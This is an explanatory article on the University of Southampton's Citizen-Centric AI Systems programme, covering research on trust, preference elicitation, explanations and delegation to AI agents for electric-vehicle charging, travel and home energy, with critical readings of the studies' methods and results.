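# Citizen-Centric AI Systems at Southampton: research on trust, explanations and delegation to AI agents

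## What does the Southampton programme mean by AI that citizens can trust?

Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) is a research programme at the University of Southampton in England. Its researchers design software agents, which are programs that make decisions or act towards a goal with some independence from their users. They also study what would let ordinary people trust these agents to act for them. Most of the work concerns electric-vehicle charging, travel and home energy. Sebastian Stein, a computer scientist who specialises in systems of interacting agents and people, leads the programme. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, pays for it through a Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship.

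*New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI* (University of Southampton, 2020) announced the award in November 2020 as £1.4 million over five years. Stein was one of 15 researchers who shared a £20 million government investment. Stein's conference slides, *Citizen-Centric AI Systems* (2022), give the term as 2021 to 2025, so on those dates the fellowship is over. The work has continued. In November 2026 CCAIS still described itself as funded by the fellowship, and it listed a current team and new conference papers, but no end date or extension. A 2026 paper from the group also credits the grant, but papers often appear after a grant closes, so this does not show that UKRI extended it.

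Besides charging and travel, the 2020 plans included disaster response, medical advice during epidemics, and work on policing and national security with Dstl, the government's defence laboratory. Charging, travel and home energy suit the programme because in each, many people want something scarce at once (a rapid charger, a taxi at eight in the morning, cheap renewable power), and a provider can share it out well only by learning what each person needs. That information is private, and people have a reason to misstate it. A driver who claims to be in a hurry, for example, may get the charger first. Companies were also ready to work on these problems, including EA Technology on charging and Siemens Mobility on travel.

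### A personal agent for each citizen

*Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* (Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2023) gives the fullest account of what the programme wants to build. They presented it in a conference track for speculative ideas, and it describes a design and a research agenda, with no working system or experiment. "Citizen" means anyone who uses an AI system or is directly affected by it, expert or not. In this design, each citizen has a personal agent that learns their preferences and deals with service providers on their behalf.

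One of the paper's examples is an autonomous taxi to work. Under the proposed design, a booking would go roughly like this:

1. The citizen's travel history sits on their own device, or with a third party they trust. The taxi company does not hold a copy.
2. The personal agent works out what this person cares about, such as whether they would share a car to save money. It can infer this from earlier journeys or ask a few questions. A new agent with no journeys to learn from starts from population statistics, which a separate "preference aggregator" compiles from anonymised data.
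3. The agent sends the company only what the booking needs, say a pick-up point, a destination and a time window, and only as far as the citizen's privacy preferences allow.
4. The company's own algorithm weighs this request against everyone else's and makes an offer, perhaps with a discount for leaving later.
5. The agent responds to the offer on the citizen's behalf.
6. The citizen can find out why they got this car at this price, and can correct the agent if it has misjudged them.

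The paper does not specify how often the agent should stop and ask before the fifth step. The fourth and fifth steps are also in tension, because the personal agent acts mainly for its owner, while the system as a whole is supposed to be fair to everybody. An agent that exaggerated its owner's urgency would benefit the owner at other passengers' expense. CCAIS proposes to address this with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules and payments so that self-interested people have no reason to cheat. This is hard in practice because the provider has limited information and people's preferences keep changing.

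Stein and Yazdanpanah require four properties of such a system. Studies with users can test part of each.

| Property | What the system must do | What a study with users can test |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen-aware | Know each person's preferences, needs and constraints while respecting their privacy | Whether the agent chooses as the person would have, and how much questioning that takes. Data leaks are a matter for security testing. |
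| Citizen-beneficial | Maximise citizens' utility (how far outcomes give them what they want) and offer incentives for socially useful behaviour | Whether participants end up better off, and whether a discount changes what they do. Effects on a whole city need simulation or a very large trial. |
| Citizen-sensitive | Make fair, inclusive and equitable decisions | Whether people regard an allocation as fair. Whether it meets a given numerical standard of fairness is a calculation. |
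| Citizen-auditable | Explain its decisions, so that people can respond and change how it behaves | Whether people understand an explanation and can use it to catch a bad decision. |

Fairness is difficult to define because the standard itself depends on what people think. Stein and Yazdanpanah suggest that citizens may see fixed prices as fair in healthcare but accept transport prices that change with supply. They therefore want researchers and citizens to define measures of fairness together for each domain.

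### Trust and its near neighbours

The University of Southampton describes the programme's goal as AI that is "trusted (and trustworthy)", which combines two goals. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system whose behaviour they cannot fully check, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that trust. Stein and Yazdanpanah sometimes write of systems that are trustworthy and sometimes of systems that citizens see as trustworthy, and they treat being seen as trustworthy as a condition for widespread acceptance. This ambiguity is common. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for a user's perception of it.

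Reliance is what people do with a system, such as following or overriding it. Acceptance is their willingness to adopt it and keep it. A driver might say in a questionnaire that she trusts her charging agent. On a long motorway trip, the agent advises her to pass the next service station and charge 40 miles further on, where power is cheaper. She has 60 miles of range left, but she gets nervous and stops at the nearer station. Her stated trust is high, but she did not rely on the agent on this occasion. She still accepts it, because she keeps the app and uses it again for the drive home. Her answers and behaviour don't show whether the agent is trustworthy, which depends on things like whether the cheaper charger was working and available.

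Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review much research in which people, like her, report trusting an AI system and then do not use it, possibly because they are anxious about new technology or see the stakes as high. By contrast, in one cross-cultural study that they cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. Singh and Mayer point out in *Trust and AI* that people may also rely on something for reasons unrelated to trust, such as lacking a good alternative. For example, a driver whose car comes with only one route planner may follow it for years without trusting it much.

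Drivers' trust in a charging agent should match what the agent can do, which researchers call calibration, so it would be a mistake to judge the agent by how much drivers trust it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the standard reasoning, which is that people who trust a machine too little ignore its good advice and people who trust it too much follow it when they should not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent finds a free, working charger on 90 trips out of 100, and the driver alone would find one on 80. A driver who always overrides the agent succeeds 80 times, and one who always obeys it succeeds 90 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, a driver who somehow overrode the agent only when it was wrong would succeed 98 times. Persuading drivers to trust the agent more can therefore raise their successes from 80 to 90, but any further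 improvement depends on their knowing when to doubt it.

Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on software, as they rely on a chair, because trust involves goodwill or a sense of commitment on the other side and software has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not philosophers think they should. That seems right as psychology, but the objection still matters for a personal agent, whose appeal is that it takes its owner's side. Any real loyalty would have to come from the people who build and run it.

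### Who answers for what an agent does

If software cannot owe anyone goodwill, it matters who is answerable for it. Vahid Yazdanpanah, Stein's co-author on the 2023 paper, has led much of Southampton's work on this. In *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) explain their terms with the example of two driverless cars that meet at a crossing. Each can go or stop. Forward-looking responsibility concerns who can bring about a future outcome. In the example, the outcome is that both cars cross safely. Neither car can ensure this alone, because neither controls the other, but together they can if one goes first, so the pair is responsible. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who could have prevented something that has already happened. If the cars crash, each could have prevented it by stopping, so each is individually responsible.

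The paper then adds that a car is blameworthy only if it had a way to avoid the crash given what it knew. In the example, both cars are blameworthy despite their incomplete view of each other, because stopping would have prevented the crash whatever the other car was doing. An agent is accountable if it had a task, was able to carry it out and failed to. It is sanctionable if it is to blame for breaking a rule that carries a known penalty.

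Delegating a task does not necessarily transfer all the accountability for it. The paper mentions this only in passing, but it is the most relevant point for people who hand decisions to software. Choosing an agent unsuited to the task is a separate failing from the agent's failure to do it. If a charging agent strands a driver, the agent's side may have to account for a bad plan, and the driver for using the agent on a trip it could not handle.

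In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) apply the forward-looking idea to design. Suppose friends are planning a picnic, and Alice takes charge of transport and Bob of food. If "Alice" is an autonomous vehicle, someone has to check beforehand that it can make the trip in the expected conditions. They also recommend giving more than one agent the same duty. If only one agent in a system can perform an update and it fails, nobody can correct the problem. Adding a second agent makes the system somewhat less efficient but more resilient. They leave open the hard problem of how much each party should account for under flexible autonomy, where an agent sometimes acts alone and sometimes under close human direction.

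The backward-looking idea is meant for use after an accident. In *Computational Responsibility for Trustworthy Citizen-Centric AI*, Yazdanpanah, Williams and Stein envisage tools that help a court decide whether a vehicle's software, its hardware or its manufacturer's lack of safeguards was at fault. They expect such tools to increase citizens' trust. That is plausible, but these papers present concepts and research agendas and do not test how people would respond.

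In the group's 2026 paper on responsibility, *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues ran an experiment with software agents rather than people. They simulated 25 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with one another over many rounds. Two agents that cooperate get 6 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, so a selfish agent always does better by defecting. In the simulation, each agent counts its neighbours' points as well as its own, with a weight of w = γ^d. The agent's "elasticity", γ, sets how far it identifies with others, and d is its "distance" to a neighbour in its network, which shrinks or grows with experience. If two agents are linked only through others, the distance is estimated along the chain of connections, which is how trust spreads to strangers.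 Agents with no connection get no weight.

In the main comparison, almost 60% of games ended in mutual cooperation, more than when the agents played at random or used tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) with 10% random moves. Mutual cooperation rose with elasticity, from 22% of games at low elasticity to 64% at medium and 83% at high.

Much of this follows from the set-up. The paper scores each agent by a weighted average of both players' points, where w is the weight on the other player's points relative to the agent's own. For a single pair of agents, cooperating with a cooperator scores 6 and defecting scores 10/(1 + w), so cooperating scores higher when w exceeds two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating scores higher when w exceeds one ninth. Agents that give enough weight to each other's points will therefore cooperate, and the paper measures responsibility by cooperation.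 The newer idea is that trust can spread through a network, but comparisons with random play and tit-for-tat don't isolate its effect.

In this paper, one program can also have "trust" in another. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) uses the word in another sense, for a relation that engineers can verify mathematically by checking whether an agent is able to deliver an intended outcome in a given context. That is close to what this section has called trustworthiness. Southampton papers with "trust" in the title can therefore be about a program's estimate of another program, a proof about what a system can do, or a person's attitude, for which only research with people provides evidence.

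### What different studies can show

Different kinds of research with people measure different things. A survey records what people say. It can reach many of them, as when Stein's team asked 1,200 electric-vehicle drivers how they choose charging stops on long journeys, and it is good for learning how much opinions vary. A survey would have recorded the motorway driver as trusting her agent. Even the attitude of trust is hard to isolate because, as Everett and colleagues observe, many questionnaires measure trust and a system's perceived reliability on the same scale.

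Studies of imagined scenarios also collect statements, but the researchers control what people respond to. For example, they might describe the same charging agent to everyone but tell only half of them that it will ask before it pays. A difference between the groups then shows that asking first affects what people say they would do, although none of them actually risks running out of power.

In a game, players make choices that have consequences, often financial ones, and the researchers can decide how good the agent is. Games are the most direct way to study calibration because researchers can count how often players followed bad advice or rejected good advice. However, the game world is simplified and the stakes are small. Games borrowed from research on human trust can also be a poor fit for AI. In the classic trust game, one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Everett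 and colleagues doubt that this works when the other player is an AI that does not value money as people do.

A field trial puts the agent into people's own cars or homes, where a mistake means a cold house or a missed appointment. It provides the best evidence of how people rely on the agent over weeks or months, after the novelty has worn off. But trials tend to be small, and their participants are often volunteers who already liked the idea. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell why behaviour changed.

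Design workshops are useful earlier, when researchers do not yet know what to ask. Participants can raise a worry that no questionnaire listed, or reject the premise that they need an agent at all. A workshop of a few dozen people cannot show how common a view is, and its findings depend heavily on who attends. The workshop that Stein and Yazdanpanah held in September 2022 to validate their concept had participants from 15 organisations across industry, academia and government.

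## How well can people tell an agent what they want?

A personal agent needs information about its owner's preferences to act on their behalf. Researchers call collecting this information preference elicitation. In experiments that Stein ran before the fellowship, people who could give more detail about their preferences got worse results, even though more detail might seem likely to make an agent more faithful.

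### Bidding for electricity

*Market Interfaces for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2017) considers drivers who compete for limited power. Each driver has a software agent that buys electricity while the car is plugged in, and tells it each day how much different amounts of charge would be worth. The team ran its experiments in November 2014 and September 2015 with money from ORCHID, an earlier research project, and a Southampton grant. The main results first appeared in *Bid2Charge* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2016).

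Putting a value on charge is hard, and few people would do it every evening, because electricity is useful to a driver only for the journeys it makes possible. In the paper's example, a driver with an empty battery definitely needs to go to the office, a trip worth $20 that uses 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh). There is a 50% chance of a gym visit worth $5, which uses 4 kWh alone or 1 kWh on top of the office trip. There is also a 5% chance of an emergency call from a customer, worth $200 and using 7 kWh. For this driver, 3 kWh is worth nothing, 4 kWh is worth $2.50 and 5 kWh is worth $20. With 7 kWh, there is a 5% chance of the $200 call and a 95% chance of the office trip with a possible gym visit, worth $22.50 on average, so the charge is worth about $31.38.

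To find out how people cope, the team built an online game called Bid2Charge, in which the player drives an electric delivery van. Each day the screen shows possible deliveries, what each would pay and how likely it is to come up. The player bids for electricity and learns how much the bid has bought. The game then reveals which deliveries have come up, and the player picks from those that the battery can cover. Unused charge carries over to the next day. Under the auction's rules, the player's best bid is what the charge is worth to them.

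The team compared three ways of bidding:

| Interface | What the player enters | Example | Average profit in the 30-day game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully expressive | A separate value for every quantity | Nothing for 1–2 kWh, $2 for 3–4 kWh, $5.50 for 5–7 kWh, $10.50 for 8 kWh | $66.96 |
| Single marginal value (SMV) | One price per kWh and a maximum quantity | $1.50 per kWh, up to 4 kWh | $91.38 |
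| Finite | One of three ready-made bids | $1, $2 or $4 per kWh, for as much as the battery will hold | $91.93 |

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 130 people played one game of 30 simulated days. In the second, another 189 people played a 10-day game three times. Everyone received $2.50 plus a bonus of up to $3. The bonus was 2 cents per dollar of game profit in the first experiment and 1 cent in the second. The team assigned interfaces at random and did not tell players that there were other interfaces. Most players lived in the United States. About four in five owned a car, but only about one in eight had ever driven an electric or hybrid one.

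In the first experiment, players with either restricted interface earned over 35% more than players with the fully expressive one. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004 for each comparison, corrected for multiple comparisons). The team had expected the fully expressive interface to do at least as well as the others, since it allows every bid that they allow. Players also spent longer on the auction with the fully expressive interface (689 seconds) than with the finite one (502 seconds).

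The paper's headline figure of "up to 70%" applies to beginners, since it comes from the first game of the second experiment. In that game, SMV players earned $26.80 on average and players with the fully expressive interface earned $15.60 (p = 0.036). The second group improved markedly over the next two games and narrowed the gap, but never overtook the others. They still took about twice as long over their bids as players who chose among three options.

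The evidence for an energy saving is weaker. In the first experiment, SMV players charged about 20% less than players with the finite interface (122 kWh against 151 kWh) for nearly the same profit. Stein and colleagues suggest that having to type in a maximum may have prompted people to limit their demand. But the SMV players earned about $60 less from deliveries, so they saved energy partly by giving up journeys, which real drivers may be less willing to do. The saving also disappeared in the second experiment, possibly because there were fewer deliveries.

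In a questionnaire after the second experiment, players with the finite interface were less likely than those with the fully expressive one to call the auction needlessly complex (p = 0.04) or to report irritation or stress (p = 0.03), and they found it easier to use (p = 0.02). The groups did not differ in how hard they felt they had worked. The differences are modest across eight questions, but they are consistent with the timings.

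### Why fewer options could help

A restriction helps if it prevents more mistakes than it causes. The team calculated that a perfectly rational player would earn almost as much in this game with SMV as with the fully expressive interface. This is probably because spare charge keeps its value for later days, so a single price per kWh is a fair approximation of what the electricity is worth. If leftover charge were useless, a driver would have more reason to say "5 kWh or nothing", which neither restricted interface allows.

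The team also had a program play the game using reinforcement learning. It started with no knowledge of the game, tried different bids and gradually favoured those that earned more. Like the human players, it did worse with the fully expressive interface after the same amount of practice, because it had many more possible bids to explore. A program doesn't get bored or irritated, so the result suggests that people struggle partly because of the size of the task. However, the program is a poor guide to how fast people learn, because it needed about 100 complete games to reach profits similar to those people made in their first.

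The learning program was still useful for design. It earned more when it practised with a finite interface whose top bid was $3 instead of $4, so the team tried both versions on people in the second experiment. People also did better with the $3 version. The rational strategy almost never used the top bid (2–3% of the time), so a designer who assumed rational users would have seen no reason to prefer either version. People and the learning program picked it in 11–26% of cases, so lowering it made their mistakes cheaper.

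It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real cars. Players completed a simulated month of charging in minutes, and the gap in profit between the best and worst interfaces in the first experiment was worth about 50 cents in bonus pay. Missing a real journey would matter more, and Stein and colleagues expect real drivers to be more cautious. The game also told players what each journey was worth. Real drivers would have to work that out themselves, so an interface that requires exact values looks even less promising.

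### Learning from the routes that drivers choose

An agent can also infer values from people's choices instead of asking people to state them. During the fellowship period, Stein's team took this approach with EVtonomy, a planner for charging stops on long journeys.

The work began with a survey of 1,278 drivers who had charged on long journeys. The University of Southampton's *New app to assist drivers of electric vehicles* (2022) reports that the team ran it from 19 April to 5 May 2022, online and in person at rapid-charging stations in Cobham, Fleet and Winchester and at an electric-vehicle show in Farnborough. Over a third of the drivers were dissatisfied with charging on long trips. The sample was not random, since people at charging stations and electric-vehicle shows already use rapid chargers or take an interest in electric cars. But a later survey at charging points, reported in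 *EV charging challenges drivers experiences on motorways and major A roads* (2025), had a similar result, with only two thirds satisfied.

In the survey described in *Personalised electric vehicle charging stop planning through online estimators* (Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu, 2024), drivers chose up to ten of 17 possible reasons for picking a charging station and ranked them. The reasons included speed, cost, safety, toilets, easy payment and a nearby playground. Drivers' priorities varied widely, so a planner that gives everyone the fastest route would suit only some of them.

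The paper's learning algorithm assumes that a driver scores each route by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much it matters:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here u is the route's utility to the driver, each x is a feature such as charging cost or travel time, and each w is a weight between −1 and 1. The agent does not know the weights at the start. It learns them as follows:

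1. It makes 100 random guesses, each a full set of weights.
2. When the driver enters a trip, it generates possible routes with charging stops. It offers a short list made up of the route that looks best on its current estimate and some others picked at random.
3. The driver chooses one.
4. The agent checks each guess against every choice the driver has made so far, and counts how many it would have predicted. It drops guesses that keep failing.
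5. It replaces them with new guesses. Most recombine weights from successful guesses and the rest are random, much as breeding and mutation work in evolution.
6. Its new estimate is an average of all the guesses, in which a guess with more correct predictions counts for more: W = Σsₑwₑ / Σsₑ, where wₑ is the set of weights in guess e and sₑ is its number of successes. The agent uses this estimate to pick the best-looking route for the next trip.

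This example uses invented figures and only two features, time and cost. One route takes 4 hours and costs £30, and another takes 4.5 hours and costs £18. A driver who picks the faster route pays £12 to save half an hour, so she values her time at £24 an hour or more. Suppose the agent has only three guesses at that value, £10, £30 and £50 an hour. Only the £30 and £50 guesses fit her choice, so the agent averages them and estimates £40. On the next trip, she declines to pay £10 to save 15 minutes, a rate of £40 an hour. Only the £10 and £30 guesses fit this choice. The £30 guess has now been right twice and the others once each, so the average, weighted by these counts, falls to £30.

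The inference assumes that a driver's past choices show what she will want later. If she took the fast route because she was late for a wedding, the agent may misjudge what she wants on her next holiday. Shafipour and colleagues plan to have the agent learn how preferences change with circumstances, such as whether drivers are in a rush and who is travelling with them.

### What the tests of the algorithm measured

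The tests used simulated drivers, with preferences based on the rankings of 1,000 survey participants. The team converted the rankings into weights with the formula w = 1/p, where p is a feature's rank, so a driver who ranked cost second and speed third got weights of 1/2 and 1/3. (The paper's worked example gives 1/5 for a second-ranked feature, apparently by mistake.) The tests used four of the 17 reasons: speed, cost, restaurants and toilets. Each simulated driver travelled across small artificial maps with 20 or 80 charging stations and always chose the route with the highest utility.

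The algorithm learned faster than a decision tree, a standard statistical model of choice and a reinforcement learning method. Its average error was the lowest from the second interaction onwards, and after a few interactions the chosen route also fell short of the best one by significantly less. The paper reports how many interactions it took for the error in the weights to fall to 0.01. This accuracy is surprising because choices reveal only the ratios between weights, so a driver who cared twice as much about everything would choose the same routes. To be this accurate for drivers in general, the algorithm would need the weights to be on a common scale, and the paper does not describe putting them on one.

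The test also favored the algorithm, because the simulated drivers followed the formula it assumes and never changed their minds or misread the screen. Real people provided the rankings, but the 1/p rule set the strengths of their preferences, so a second-ranked feature always counted half as much as the first, whether the driver thought them nearly equal or far apart.

The results show that the algorithm can learn quickly from consistent choices, but not whether drivers would rely on it. A driver might reject a stop that matches her preferences perfectly because she doubts that the charger works. Testing whether drivers would rely on the algorithm would take a trial with real drivers.

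The app itself uses a simpler method. *EVtonomy* (Augustin, Shafipour and Stein, 2024) describes a version in which drivers state on a settings page how much they care about cost and time, and the planner searches for a route to match. This version does not learn from drivers' choices, although the university's 2022 announcement and CCAIS's project page both describe an app that learns. It also cannot account for waiting times or charger availability, which the team lists as future work. These may matter more to a driver with little range left than getting the balance between cost and time right.

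EVtonomy has since become a company. CCAIS's *EVtonomy: from research to a spin-out* (2023) names Shafipour and Stein as co-founders, and CCAIS now lists Shafipour as chief executive. At one point CCAIS invited drivers to sign up to help test the app, but no results from those tests or any other live trial seem to have been published. The 2024 paper on the algorithm leaves real-world trials to future work.

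### Heating and loosely worded requests at home

At home, people give instructions more often and with less thought. Southampton's research on heating agents predates the fellowship. In a doctoral thesis, Auffenberg (2017) designed an agent that predicts when its users will be comfortable and tries to keep them comfortable while using less energy. *A Comfort-Based Approach to Smart Heating and Air Conditioning* (2017) explains that such predictions need to be personal because the usual models rely on population averages and often misjudge the temperature a particular person prefers.

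At CCAIS, Gongwei (Alvin) Shi worked on heating and cooling that balances a household's discomfort against its electricity bill. Shi's CCAIS profile describes using preferences first to train the system and then to adjust it as the occupants' wishes change. The profile gives no results and mentions no test in a home.

The newer work is on assistants that accept vague requests. CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric AI for Resilient IoT Systems (CAIR)* (2025) presents CAIR, a smart-home assistant for requests such as "make the room comfortable". It runs entirely on a device in the home, which keeps the household's data private. CAIR first looks for a matching stored routine or setting. If there is none, a small language model guesses what the person means and turns the guess into commands for devices such as the heating and lights. If the person then says "No, warmer", CAIR changes the setting and stores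 the correction. CCAIS reports no test of CAIR with users.

Two of the same researchers have published measurements of a similar assistant. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, sort requests into direct ones ("turn on bedroom light"), indirect ones ("the room is too hot") and ambiguous ones ("I want to relax"). AdaHome carries out the first two kinds at once but shows its plan for an ambiguous request and waits for approval or correction. It remembers the answer. When a similar request comes in, it gives each remembered case a weight of

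w = S³ × e^(−0.1t)

where S is how similar the two requests are in meaning and t is the number of days since the earlier one. The estimated probability that the person wants a device on is the share of the total weight that belongs to cases in which it was on.

With these settings a memory loses about half its weight every week, which suits daily habits better than weekly ones. Suppose someone always wants the lamp off for a film on Friday, but one Friday asks for it on. A week later that exception has a weight of 0.50, and all the earlier Fridays together total at most 0.49, so AdaHome would give "on" a very slightly higher probability than "off". If the films were nightly, one exception after four normal evenings would give "on" a probability of only 24%.

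Lim and colleagues tested AdaHome on 90 typed commands in a simulated home with 12 devices. It carried out 87% of direct commands correctly, compared with 41–63% for three other designs running on the same small language model. It was also the fastest, though on a cheap computer it took about 10 seconds to act on a direct command. For ambiguous commands, a second language model rated 89% of its plans appropriate, but this doesn't show that the plans were what a particular person wanted. The program that sorts requests was right only 76% of the time, so AdaHome may sometimes fail to ask for approval when it should.

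To test AdaHome's memory, the researchers wrote 30 sequences of eight requests each. In sequences with a steady routine, AdaHome matched the preference 88% of the time, compared with 53% for a system that added past requests to the model's instructions. After a temporary change, AdaHome returned to the old habit in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for the other system. The memory handles only "on" and "off", so it could not learn how warm someone likes a room. The researchers invented all the preferences, and they say long-term studies with users are still needed.

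*Sasha* (2023), from another group, describes a comparable language-model assistant for vague household requests, which seven participants tried in open-ended sessions. Lim and colleagues rebuilt it as one of the three rival designs, but switched off its step for user feedback so that they could automate the test. Only 30% of this version's responses to ambiguous commands passed, largely because it tends to do nothing when it can't determine what the person means.

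## How much control do people give an agent, and what do explanations change?

Even after an agent has learned something about its owner's preferences, the owner still has to decide how much it may do without asking. Stein and Yazdanpanah argue that explanations should help with this by showing people what the system is for, as well as describing a component's inputs and outputs, so that they can monitor and correct it. Developers need to know how robust and accurate the software is, while end users need to know how well it works in their own situation. Users could then adjust the system to their values within the limits of the law. For instance, a household might have its agent buy only renewable power even when that costs more.

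CCAIS also has the harder aim of explaining sequences of decisions whose effects, including effects on fairness, may appear only later. Most research on explanation concerns one-off decisions.

A charging example with invented figures shows the difficulty. An electric car uses 10 kWh a day. On Monday night, its agent can buy Wednesday's power at 20p per kWh or wait until Tuesday night. The forecast gives an 80% chance of strong wind, which would cut Tuesday's price to 10p, and a 20% chance of a calm night, which would raise it to 40p. Buying on Monday costs £2. Waiting costs 0.8 × £1 + 0.2 × £4 = £1.60 on average, so the agent waits. Tuesday night turns out calm, and the driver pays £4.

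If she asks why Tuesday's charge was so expensive, the agent could truthfully answer that the price was high and the battery was low, but the decision that mattered was to wait on Monday. A useful explanation would include the forecast, the £2 alternative and the fact that waiting usually saves money. Without that explanation, she might tell the agent never to wait, which would cost her an extra 40p on average each time the same choice came up.

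These are aims rather than findings. CCAIS lists researchers who work on explainability (Zhaoxing Li), collaboration between people and AI (Jim Dilkes) and trustworthy agents (Adrian Low), but the list gives only their topics. Earlier trials at Southampton and experiments elsewhere test some of the assumptions behind the aims.

### An agent that switches electricity tariffs

Two of the Southampton trials came from ORCHID, the project that also helped fund the charging game, but Stein was not a researcher on either trial. In *Tariff Agent* (2015), Alan, Costanza and colleagues gave people an agent that could choose a new electricity tariff for their home every day. The tariffs were imaginary, but a meter recorded the household's real consumption. The team deducted the cost of each day's electricity from the participant's budget, and the participant kept what was left as a shopping voucher.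 Ten people took part for 14 days with £30 each, and another 12 for 42 days with £80 each.

In the first trial, the choice was between a fixed price of 15p per kWh and three tariffs that depended on the wind. The riskiest charged 3p for electricity that wind power could cover and 23p for the rest:

cost = 3 × min(c, w) + 23 × max(0, c − w)

Here c is the home's consumption and w is the wind power available to it, both in kWh. A home that used 8 kWh would pay 64p if wind covered 6 kWh and 144p if it covered only 2 kWh, compared with 120p at the fixed price. The agent had to predict both c and w a day ahead. For consumption it used the previous day's figure, which users could correct if they planned to do laundry or go away. The second trial left out wind power and used tariffs with different standing charges and unit prices.

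Users could change the agent's level of autonomy at any time:

| Setting | What the agent did | People who chose it, 14-day trial | People who chose it, 42-day trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion-only (the default) | Sent a text suggesting a switch, and made it if the user replied "Yes" | 5 of 10 never left it | 8 of 12 never left it |
| Semi-autonomous | Switched, then sent a text confirming the change | 5 | 4 |
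| Fully autonomous | Switched without sending a confirmation | 0 | 0 |

Everyone started on suggestion-only, so some of this caution may be inertia. The two automatic settings made the same switches and differed only in whether the agent sent a confirmation text. Nine people across the two trials were willing to let the agent decide, and all of them kept the text. In the second trial, users could also cut the agent's daily reports to one a week, but none did.

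The interviews suggest several reasons for this. One participant wanted to know whenever something changed. Another was too busy to choose tariffs but said the texts made her feel in control. A third used them as a reminder to check the agent's forecast. Checking the forecast was useful because people knew about guests and washing days and the agent did not. In the longer trial, participants entered their own forecasts 110 times, and 85 (77%) led to the best tariff. The agent predicted the best tariff correctly 65% of the time overall. The comparison is rough, since people may have stepped in on days that were easy to predict. Over the whole trial, the tariffs chosen by hand or by the agent were the best available 61% of the time, so participants did not beat the agent in general.

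Most participants in the second trial said they trusted the agent's decisions, and they mostly blamed themselves for its mistakes, for example because they had not told it about a change of plan. Alan and colleagues attribute this to flexible autonomy, arguing that people who could adjust the agent felt in control and therefore responsible. That is plausible, but no group used an agent with a fixed level of autonomy for comparison. One man took self-blame too far. He decided that the errors were always his own fault and began to trust the agent more than himself, although it was wrong about one day in three.

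Participants did not always take in the explanations on the screen. The home page indicated that the agent used the previous day's consumption, but some participants believed it was learning their habits and improving. A second page showed each past day's forecast, tariff and savings or losses. This page recorded a sequence of decisions, but it did not have to explain delayed effects because each decision affected only one day's bill.

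The participants were mostly well educated, and the team recruited them through personal contacts. The stakes were also low. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2014) note in *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching*, an earlier report on the first trial, that the way they simulated the wind probably kept savings small. Trust in the agent may also have depended on who ran it, which in this case was a university. All the participants in the first trial distrusted energy companies, and many in the second wanted the government or an independent body to own such a system.

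### Thermostats that respond to prices

A bad tariff cost participants a few pence, but a bad heating decision could leave them cold. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, had 30 households heat their homes for a month with a thermostat that responded to simulated prices, which changed every half hour and ranged from 5p to 35p. Each household had a £100 budget and kept what it did not spend. The team compared three designs, with ten households each:

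- **Manual.** Users set sliders for the temperature they wanted at different prices.
- **Direct learning.** Whenever a user pressed the plus or minus button, the thermostat updated its estimate of the temperature they wanted at each price and heated to that estimate. A change of half a degree could take several presses.
- **Indirect learning.** The thermostat held the temperature the user had chosen for an hour, then went back to its estimate.

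In interviews with 26 households, everyone was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, though one man said it must be very easy to override. The researchers found no significant differences between the three designs in how people used them, how warm they kept their homes or how much they saved. But each design had only ten households, and these varied widely, so the trial could have missed sizeable differences. For example, households with indirect learning spent £30 on average, while the other two groups spent £55.

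In interviews, some users thought the two learning thermostats were learning times and days, when both took account only of price and temperature. This mistake was more common with indirect learning, which the team had designed to hide the algorithm's complexity. A person with the wrong idea of what a thermostat learns will correct it in the wrong way. For example, someone who turns the heating down at bedtime, expecting the thermostat to learn when bedtime is, teaches it to keep the house cooler whenever power costs the same as it did then. One woman with a direct learning thermostat understood that it followed the price, but found her home too warm at night and wanted to decide more for herself. A better explanation would not have solved her problem, because she needed a thermostat that could take account of the time.

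### Experiments with charging agents

Researchers at the University of Lübeck and the Honda Research Institute Europe have used imagined situations to vary how much control and information people have. In *Who's in Charge of Charging?* (2023), Kühne, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues asked 91 people to imagine that their car was charging before they met friends, and that an agent could use more of their own solar power by extending the charging time. For half of the participants, the agent suggested two later finishing times. For the rest, it extended the charging automatically and gave them a limited time to veto the change. Everyone saw the expected share of solar power, and half also saw the weather forecast and the expected amount of solar power.

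People were much more likely to accept a later finish when the agent had already extended the charging, although the researchers had predicted more cooperation with the less automated agent. The regression coefficient of 2.80 implies that the odds were about 16 times as high (e^2.80), for example 80% of people accepting instead of 20%. Kühne and colleagues interpret this as greater willingness to cooperate. A simpler explanation is that doing nothing meant a later finish with the automatic agent and no change with the other. People did not rate the automatic agent as more cooperative, and how much they liked the agent had almost no correlation with whether they accepted a later finish.

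The extra information slightly improved people's reported understanding of the agent but did not change what they did. This is weak evidence about explanations because the manipulation check failed. People who saw more information did not feel significantly better informed.

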